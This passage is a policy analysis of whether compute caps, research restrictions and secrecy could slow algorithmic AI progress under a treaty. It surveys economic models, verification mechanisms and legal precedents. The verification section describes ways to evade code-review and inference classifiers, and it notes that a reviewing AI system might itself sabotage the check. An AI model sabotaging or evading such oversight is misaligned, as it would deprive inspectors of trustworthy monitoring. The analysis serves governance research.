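| Byte-pair encoding | Cuts text into units | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | Basic design of the network | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 3.5 hours |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 | 12 hours |
| FlashAttention | Uses a chip's memory more efficiently | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 2.3 days |
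| ZeRO | Divides a model's memory needs among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 | Needs more chips |

Barnett then found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For the same reason, he doubts that American export controls on chips do much to slow algorithmic research in rival countries.

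Even half is probably an overestimate of what the caps would have prevented, because the test for the hardware cap is based on the chips researchers had, and a team with fewer chips can often compensate by running them for longer.

MIRI's draft treaty would leave up to 16 H100s unregistered, so researchers could do much of this work on eight H100s without being inspected.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these are faster ways to do a calculation and get the same answer, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some, like ZeRO, need many chips for a short time, and a cap on hardware would hinder those more than a cap on operations.

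However, algorithmic research has come to require more compute. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the amount used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year. Computation per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Eight H100s would need about ten years to do that much computation, so a strict cap could start to slow research. But these amounts are 10 to 100 times smaller than those used for the frontier models of 2025, so a cap that stops only frontier runs would not affect the experiments.

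Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and later work that checked whether a method still helped in large runs. If the Transformer's inventors used 100 times the published total, eight H100s would need two weeks instead of a few hours to do the same amount of computation, which is still feasible. The missing checks at scale matter more, because a small team might invent a method that helps only in large runs and have no way to find that out.

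Barnett also left out post-training and the unpublished methods of closed companies. He thought post-training research might need less compute, since post-training itself used little at the time, but he warned that this could change as companies spent more on reinforcement learning.

Researchers would also adapt to a cap. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner and perhaps turn to methods that suit small training runs. Such methods would be a problem for a verifier, because a hidden cluster can use them.

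### Labour and compute as inputs to research

Economists describe research with a formula that relates its inputs to its output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use two inputs, the compute that researchers spend on experiments (K) and research labour (L):

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the efficiency of existing methods, and F combines compute and labour into research effort. If φ is below 1, percentage gains get harder to find as methods improve. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work when many people do research at once, and θ is a constant.

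How much a compute limit slows algorithmic research depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and ideas eventually need expensive tests, so adding researchers only makes the wait for chips longer.

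The table shows research effort after a tenfold cut in experiment compute, as a share of its original level, with both inputs weighted equally.

| σ | Compute cut to a tenth | Same cut, with ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 20% |
| 1 | 32% | 100% |
| 2.58 | 46% | 350% |

The cut in compute slows research considerably in every row if labour stays the same. If labour grows tenfold, research ranges from almost stopped to more than three times as fast as before.

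Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips become cheaper relative to researchers, companies buy more compute per researcher. A large increase suggests that companies can easily replace one with the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations.

They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models. Compute has become cheaper, but frontier models have grown so fast that each experiment now costs more relative to a researcher. Labour's share of spending fell anyway, which suggests that companies could not replace the experiments with people. This version estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which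 would mean that experiments and labour are perfect complements.

The data are too weak to show which of the two is right. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and they estimated many of the salaries. They acknowledge that the near-frontier result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

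Even if that result is right, a cap on the size of training runs would not necessarily slow research. Only a limit on total research compute would make near-frontier experiments scarce, because the number a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier run. Suppose a treaty limits runs to 10²⁵ FLOP and a company has 10²⁷ FLOP a year for research. It can run 100 experiments a year at the full legal size, and more each year if it keeps buying chips.

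### What happens when compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a stronger case for compute limits. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research. Algorithmic efficiency then eventually grows in proportion to experiment compute, so halving the growth of all research and training compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

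They applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. On those projections, systems with a one-month time horizon arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years. As a partial test, they checked whether the time horizon rises steadily with training compute in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. It roughly does, though they don't consider this decisive.

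A complete freeze in experiment compute would not stop progress at once. Solving their equation for constant compute gives

A = (1 + βrt)^(1/β)

where t is the number of years since the freeze, r is the natural logarithm of g before it, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Take their estimate of 3.5 for g, and suppose that experiment compute had been growing fourfold a year. Three years after the freeze, efficiency would have risen about 4-fold with λ at 1, or 8-fold with λ at 0.5. Without the freeze it would have risen 43-fold.

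That would keep a threshold useful for considerably longer, but much of the result follows from the assumption that labour doesn't matter. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model in an appendix, efficiency can keep growing on fixed compute as long as the supply of labour grows.

### When AI systems do the research

Companies need years to train more human researchers, but they can run more copies of an AI system as soon as they have the chips. Whitfill and Wu write the total labour supply as

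L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is human labour, K_inf is the compute available for inference and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher at the starting level of efficiency. Since A appears in the formula, a better algorithm lets the same chips do more research, which may lead to another better algorithm.

Inspectors would find it hard to recognise AI systems doing algorithmic research. This work runs as inference, so a threshold on training compute doesn't count it, and from outside the machines it looks like serving customers. Freezing the number of chips doesn't stop the amount of this work from growing either.

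*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways that better AI can add to research. Each unit of compute can do more of the work that AI already does, and more capable systems can take over tasks that previously only people could do. The tasks still left to people limit total research output, because research needs all of its parts. However, the paper's model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it can't settle whether limiting chips would slow algorithmic research.

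The most detailed evidence from a company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

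Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR was much less certain of its 80 percent estimate for AI's share. It notes that Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A verifier would particularly want that analysis because it bears on whether a shortage of experiment compute would slow the company.

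A small experiment gives more direct evidence about labour. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear measure of success, and it compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI.

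Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than twice the labour. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If experiment compute matters as much as labour for improving algorithms and doesn't increase, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour has to rise about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

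By the same arithmetic, a tenfold gain in labour offsets a tenfold cut in experiment compute if the weights are equal and σ is 1. If Cotra is right, such a cut would only slow Anthropic's algorithmic research to about its old speed, as long as the company kept enough chips to run its AI researchers.

Tadepalli gives compute more of the credit for the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so labour and compute grow together. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute. By that formula, a tenfold cut in compute would reduce progress to 35 percent of its original pace, and making up the loss would take 6.6 times as much labour.

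Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its progress in October 2026. The companies may differ in how much they use AI for research or how they measure progress. A verifier can't safely apply Anthropic's figure to every company, but the fastest-moving company matters most for a threshold.

### Acceleration on a fixed stock of chips

Researchers have long debated whether AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. This is a practical question for a compute-only regime, because a treaty that froze the world's stock of chips would create those conditions.

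Davidson describes the dispute in terms of a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, a 10 percent increase in research effort makes algorithms more than 10 percent more efficient, so the same chips can run over 10 percent more AI research and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the one before and progress slows.

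Methods that save more compute in larger runs could make past values of r misleading. Suppose a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in small runs and by a factor of 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. A company that discovers it early and then enlarges its runs will record the fourfold gain, though much of that gain came from the extra compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't see the increase from 1.1 to 4.

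Davidson accepts that this makes a runaway acceleration less likely, but expects the correction to be small because companies probably measure new methods against recent ones. In his invented example of a year's progress, the measured gain is 3.3 and the gain at a fixed run size is 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, this difference lowers r by about a quarter, which would bring an estimate of 1.2 below the critical value of 1 but leave an estimate of 1.5 above it.

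The correction is larger over longer periods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to compare pretraining progress with and without growth in compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At constant compute, the doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of 7, and most of the gain would have come from the Transformer alone. Forethought infers that a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied.

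It isn't clear that this applies to finished models. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning also depends on scale, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce its successes, but it finds no conclusive evidence. The large runs companies have already done may also have made possible methods that nobody has explored yet, so past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP may not predict progress under a freeze at 10²⁶.

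In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration. They calculated that, for this to happen, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual effect at roughly 9 percent, based on engineers' reported gains since coding agents launched. They consider both figures very uncertain and found signs that the effect was growing, but a shortage of human judgement, experiment compute, inference compute or data could weaken it.

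### How much slowing a verifier may assume

If an agreement limits only the size of training runs, its designers should assume that algorithmic research won't slow. Such a cap might halve the pace of pretraining research because of scale dependence, but AI assistance may already have doubled the pace at the fastest company, and these effects roughly cancel. Companies could also use the chips they no longer need for giant runs for experiments.

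A limit on total research compute could do more, provided that it also covers the inference compute used by AI systems that do research. As a favourable case, a designer might assume that the limit halves the pace of algorithmic progress. This replaces g with its square root, so 6 becomes about 2.4 and every waiting time doubles. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP would then fit on 1,000 chips after about 28 months instead of 14. The regime should still be able to cope with 14 months, because the estimates of σ vary too widely to rule it out.

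Neither limit does much to keep developers from using methods that researchers have already found. A developer with a hidden cluster can copy those methods without repeating the experiments, so there is no reason to lower the estimated catch-up rate for the first years.

Companies hold data that could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to report how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates compute, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Until verifiers have such figures from every large developer, an agreement that depends on slower algorithmic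 progress will need rules on the research itself.

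## Overseeing research on algorithms

A research restriction forbids or controls certain work on AI methods, however little compute it uses. If it succeeded, it would slow algorithmic progress directly, which limits on chips can't be relied on to do. But inspectors would have to watch people, documents and ideas, which are all harder to observe than a data centre.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal for overseeing research on algorithms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft treaty that would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do it safely. They call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea, but consider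 it necessary here because algorithms improve steadily and sometimes suddenly, and because an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute.

### Three reasons for restricting research

The argument from steady progress relies on a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same level of assurance, verifiers would have to find clusters a third as large each year. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, and that limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong to attempt.

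This argument is sound, although the figure of 3 could be too low or too high. Most estimates for finished models are higher, but a cap on training runs would itself remove some of the gains in pretraining. Any remaining progress would still make a fixed limit less effective over time.

The Transformer is the example of a sudden jump. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared 103 Transformers with 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks such as LSTMs. They estimated that the new design cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, though the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7. At a factor of 7.2, a training run that used to need 10,000 chips would need about 1,400. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, with the amounts of compute typical of 2017, a modern Transformer is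 about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, though part of that gain comes from later refinements.

A sudden jump in algorithmic efficiency does more damage than the same progress spread over two years, because a panel that reviews thresholds has no time to react. But the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of training runs, so a similar discovery under a strict cap would do less harm than a full 77-fold saving in compute. A large saving at every scale would do the most harm, though past improvements of that kind were mostly small.

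The case for worrying about a new approach rests on an analogy with people, who learn from far less data than current AI systems do. Scher and colleagues infer that much more data-efficient algorithms exist. Such algorithms might not save compute, however, since they could learn more from each word by doing more computation on it. Barnett treats new approaches as more speculative than continued ordinary progress, and nobody has a good estimate of when one might arrive. This kind of research is also the hardest to police because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, it might take only a few researchers with commonly available hardware.

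Algorithms have improved steadily for a long time, which is reason enough to consider restricting research on them, even without a surprise breakthrough. Whether a restriction is practical depends first on what it would forbid.

### Deciding what to restrict

The draft covers research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training outside monitored facilities, and research into better AI chips, because a hidden data centre with more efficient chips would draw less power. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

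A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, would sort the restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and stop "prohibited" research. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work, or host it on their computers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example of research that would be hard to sort. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that the method can dramatically improve both a language model's usability and its alignment, which is how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

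If somebody invented this method while the draft treaty was in force, the division could prohibit it because it makes general-purpose models more useful. But the halt is supposed to give researchers time to solve alignment, and a ban would take away one of their tools. The division could instead classify the method as controlled and let a few monitored laboratories develop it. Everyone who worked there would then know the method and could explain it to others in a short conversation.

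Reviewers would also have to judge methods before anyone had tried them at full size. A scale-dependent innovation may look nearly worthless in the small experiment a researcher submits for approval. The division would let such methods through if it allowed everything that looked harmless, but prohibiting everything that might matter would stop a large part of machine learning. Scher and colleagues hope the restriction would do negligible damage outside AI, but expect it may have to be somewhat broad within AI.

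The draft lets the division move the boundaries as conditions change. This flexibility is probably necessary because the field develops so quickly, but a project that researchers began legally could become an offence.

### Ways to check compliance

In his later paper on verification, Scher asks how governments could check compliance with the boundary once they had drawn it, but leaves open where to draw it. He considers three kinds of violator: secret state programmes, established AI companies, and academics with few resources. He lists 28 mechanisms and groups them by target.

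| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers, review before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of inference, limits on which models a chip may run |
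| Non-proliferation | 3 | Stopping the spread of algorithms, data and AI systems that can do AI research |

Five of the 28 measures are not verification in the usual sense. For example, world leaders might declare publicly that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. Other measures are easy to carry out but weak. Several employees could sign a statement that their company does no forbidden research, but that wouldn't hinder a competent cheater. The list also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they work for screening staff.

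Whistleblower channels are the most practical way to learn of a secret project. Someone who knows about one sends evidence through a secure channel, anonymously if they wish, and the verifiers investigate. The draft treaty would void any confidentiality agreement that prevented such reports and would offer asylum to informants and their families. Governments could also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues mention payment only as an option, because a state might object that others were paying its citizens to betray it.

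Governments could open these channels now. They would work best against companies and large state programmes, where many people know about the work and some may be frightened by it. They would probably miss a small group of committed believers, and would be little use against a project whose researchers were mostly AI systems.

Automated code review applies to organisations that have declared themselves to the verifiers, such as today's AI companies. An AI system would read their code, experiment logs and research documents and look for forbidden work. To protect trade secrets, it would report only its finding, for instance that a file contains a new training algorithm. This would catch accidental or careless violations but miss code that somebody wrote on a private laptop and never submitted.

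Programmers already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, so a trial version could be ready fairly soon. A version that rival governments trusted would take longer. Inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code and had run the version it submitted. A cryptographically signed log of the company's software might help. Inspectors would also have to trust the reviewing system, but a clever programmer could trick it, and the system itself might sabotage the check.

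Inspectors review training runs for the results of forbidden research. Under the draft, anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both countries' inspectors must agree in writing before the run starts. An unfamiliar technique suggests that somebody has done forbidden research.

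Reviewing runs on monitored clusters would catch a laboratory that had developed a method on a few hidden chips and needed a large cluster to use it. It works especially well for scale-dependent innovations, which are useful mostly in large runs. But inspectors can't review a run on a cluster they haven't found, so reviews offer less protection as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Inspectors could start with manual reviews. The technology for confirming what a chip ran still needs a lot of development.

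Monitoring inference is meant to catch AI systems that do the research themselves. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) would scan users' requests, the model's answers and its tool use, and flag work on AI algorithms. Many AI companies already use classifiers to detect people seeking help with biological weapons. Scher expects little difficulty in adding AI research to the list of forbidden uses. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the classifier scans everything on every chip.

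Users could also disguise their requests, or run a model on a small cluster that nobody monitors, so Scher thinks inference monitoring gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant clusters. A stricter rule would let chips run only approved models. The closest existing technology, the digital locks on films and software, has a poor record.

### Few experts and small ideas

The number of people worth watching is manageable. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in the announcements and papers for six leading models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimate that the top developers employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Verifiers could regularly interview the best-known researchers and notice if many of them left for an undisclosed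 employer. Barnett thinks this would make it hard for a government to staff a secret programme without attracting attention, though researchers could move to a country that refused interviews.

The need for large tests also helps the verifier. People in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. A laboratory that wants to be sure of a method must therefore try it on more chips, and larger groups of chips are easier to detect.

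Most researchers would probably obey a law restricting research on algorithms. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If he is right, such a law would achieve far more than a limit on research compute. In a favourable case, that limit might double the time before a dangerous run fits in a hidden cluster.

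Suppose efficiency grows sixfold a year before the restriction. If research effort falls to a tenth and progress slows in proportion, efficiency would grow by a factor of only about 1.2 a year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then come within reach of a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips after nearly 12 years instead of 14 months. But researchers duplicate much of one another's work, so a tenth of the effort might still produce a third of the progress. In that case, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and the wait would be about three and a half years. Scher calls his figure speculative. The calculation also leaves out existing methods that a cheat has yet to copy.

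Algorithmic ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that an algorithmic secret can be just a couple of lines of code. Small experiments are also hard to detect. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

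Research is harder to oversee when AI systems do it. An AI system doesn't change jobs or answer an inspector's questions, and its owner can copy it at will. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A cheat would then need only a capable model and some unmonitored chips. However, verifiers would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems closely than to monitoring people closely.

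Once AI can research algorithms on its own, enforcing a restriction on that research depends on finding hidden chips, the task the restriction was meant to make easier. The restriction therefore has a better chance of working if it starts before then. Scher suggests preventing developers from building AI systems that can do this research, for instance by limiting code to 5 percent of the training data. That may come too late, because AI already speeds up research at Anthropic and governments can't recall capable models whose weights are public.

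### Precedents for controlling knowledge

The most thorough restrictions on research concern nuclear weapons, and physicists began them voluntarily. From 1940, Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher (2025) recount this episode in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts might treat AI regulation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produced it, unless officials chose to release it.

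Nine states have nuclear weapons. There are no widely known reports of any other group obtaining them, but secrecy is only one possible reason. A person who learns how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and governments control both. By contrast, a better AI algorithm reduces the need for chips, the material that an AI agreement controls, so a leak would weaken both secrecy and the limits on chips. Much of the knowledge about AI algorithms is already public, and private companies hold most of the rest.

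Invention secrecy orders reach further into civilian life. Under a 1951 American law, officials can forbid an inventor to disclose or even use an invention described in a patent application if disclosure would harm national security. The law applies to private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls (Federation of American Scientists, 2011). The federation's table *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Officials imposed 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in 2020. Each order lasts one year (Federal Register, 2025), so the government must renew thousands annually.

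The system shows that a government can routinely run a large secrecy programme, but it depends on inventors applying for patents. A company that keeps a training method to itself never has to apply, and a researcher who posts a method online has already disclosed it. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024. The government does not publish its current criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported, so the system offers little guidance on which civilian AI research should be kept secret.

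The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a model for investigating suspected violations. Any member can request a "challenge inspection", a search at short notice of any facility in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. The treaty's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's early years.

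The possibility of a search may still deter cheats, but nobody knows how the procedure would work in a serious dispute. The draft AI treaty would make searches easier to block, because its executive council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The council would start with the United States and China as members, so the treaty as written seems to let either country prevent a search of its own laboratories.

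If the council did approve a search, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. Inspectors at a chemical plant can examine tanks and pipes and take samples, but staff at a research laboratory could send the important files elsewhere and delete the originals in minutes, even if officials searched everyone who left the building.

Two less dramatic precedents fit AI better. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and verifiers could do the same at large AI companies. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful work. A similar programme could give AI researchers whose work had become illegal a reason not to join a secret project, whether or not verifiers could catch those who did.

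### Free speech, surveillance and lost benefits

The legal objection matters most in the United States, since the draft can't work without American participation. If a scheme classified AI research, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the scheme as a prior restraint, a government order that prevents speech in advance. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. To defend one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

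The government failed this test in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. In 1979, it persuaded a district court to block an article that the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein persuaded a court that encryption software he had written as an academic project counted as speech, but that case didn't reach the Supreme Court either.

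In the hydrogen bomb case, the government could point to the known destructive power of nuclear weapons. The harm from a more efficient training method is a prediction about what somebody might later build with it, so the government would struggle to call it immediate. Mark and Scher want any law on research to state what would justify a restraint, but concede that no clear precedent supports one based on speculative risks. They think a licensing system for AI models would survive a legal challenge more easily. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal. However, licensing a model wouldn't stop anybody from publishing the method used to build it.

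Many people with no interest in constitutional law would object to the surveillance. The 28 mechanisms include software that records what researchers do on their work computers and software that reads conversations with AI systems. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, although a researcher's own government could supervise. Scher warns that governments might use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

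Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might gain unrivalled power. Scher and colleagues would limit abuse of the inspection powers through narrow legal authority, international control and transparency. The comparison will persuade only people who think that superintelligence is likely and that somebody could control it. It also doesn't reassure people whose government already ignores such limits. Automated checks that report only suspected violations are a more practical answer, because inspectors don't have to read everything else.

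A restriction would also mean losing whatever the forbidden research might have achieved. Scher and colleagues point out that people could keep using existing models, and that work on drugs, materials and other specific applications could continue. That would preserve a good deal, but a general method can help many fields at once, so banning general methods would slow some of the permitted work too. The tradeoff looks reasonable to somebody who accepts their view that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies a halt that might last decades, but much worse to somebody who thinks the risk is tiny.

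### Keeping methods secret instead

Governments could leave the research legal and make its results harder to steal. This requires no treaty, and AI companies have commercial reasons to do it anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, identified 44 ways in which methods can leak, and described five levels of protection.

Levels 1 and 2 are good ordinary security. At level 3, a company also classifies its information formally, watches for disloyal employees and separates its networks. A normal business can manage all of this. Levels 4 and 5 involve isolated and shielded facilities, background checks to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

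Methods are harder to protect than a model's weights because they exist in code, documents, slides and people's memories. The experts thought that attackers at every skill level could exploit human weaknesses, such as an employee who talks too freely at a conference. Some of the most important ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Rivals could learn others, such as the idea behind reasoning models, by watching how the models behaved.

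The main defence is to divide the information so that few people know a whole method. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage points out that a company that does this alone slows its own research and releases, and leaves fewer people able to check each piece of work. Companies will resent the delay, but it may suit a regime meant to slow progress. Having fewer people check the work is a loss if safety problems go unnoticed as a result.

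Secrecy mainly slows rivals who are trying to catch up, since they have to rediscover what they can't steal. It works well alongside controls on chips because a stolen training method is of limited use to somebody without the compute, data and engineers to apply it. Post-training methods that need few resources are an exception, because a small team could use one to improve a model whose weights are already public.

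Secrecy can't replace a research restriction in a regime meant to halt progress, however, because the company that keeps a secret can go on using it. Secrecy may also hinder verification, since a company that hides its methods from spies will be reluctant to show its code to foreign inspectors, and outsiders will find it harder to estimate how fast algorithms are improving. Still, protection up to level 3 is worthwhile in any regime meant to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, because companies can introduce it now at moderate cost. A rival may still get around this protection without learning the method, by training its own model on the answers of the model it wants to copy.

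## Overseeing training data and the copying of model outputs

A developer can build a better model without a new algorithm or more chips by training it on better data. Counting operations would not reveal this improvement, and a ban on algorithmic research may not cover it. The best data often comes from a stronger model that someone else paid to train.

### What better data adds at the same compute

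The simplest improvement is to filter text from the web, removing duplicates, errors and junk and keeping the informative pages. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, compares OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat's training data was a carefully selected collection of educational material. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat $73, roughly 600 times less. The post attributes a factor of 8 in the cost reduction to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips.

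The split is a guess, and its author admits having no experience training language models. If it is right, data accounts for 45 percent of the gain that didn't come from cheaper hardware, measured on a logarithmic scale. If data contributes the same share of a sixfold yearly gain, a ban that stopped all algorithmic research but left data alone would still let compute requirements fall by a factor of about 2.2 a year.

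Developers also have models write training text, such as worked solutions to problems, and discard the faulty examples. A fairly small amount of this text can matter a great deal. DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an Epoch AI estimate that these examples totaled 6.4 billion tokens. That is less than 1 percent of the text used to train Covenant-72B.

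For reinforcement learning, the valuable data is tasks that a program can grade, for instance by running tests on code. Training on such tasks more than quadrupled R1-Zero's score on the AIME competition with no further pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* rates reasoning models as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include all these gains because they compare models' scores with their training compute and credit everything else to better methods. Epoch AI explicitly counts data quality as part of algorithmic progress. To separate the effects of data and methods, researchers would have to train models with new methods on old data, but the companies with the best data keep it private. Experiments that measure prediction error aren't enough to separate these effects, since better data probably helps more on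 benchmarks and practical tasks than on predicting text.

### How a small model inherits compute

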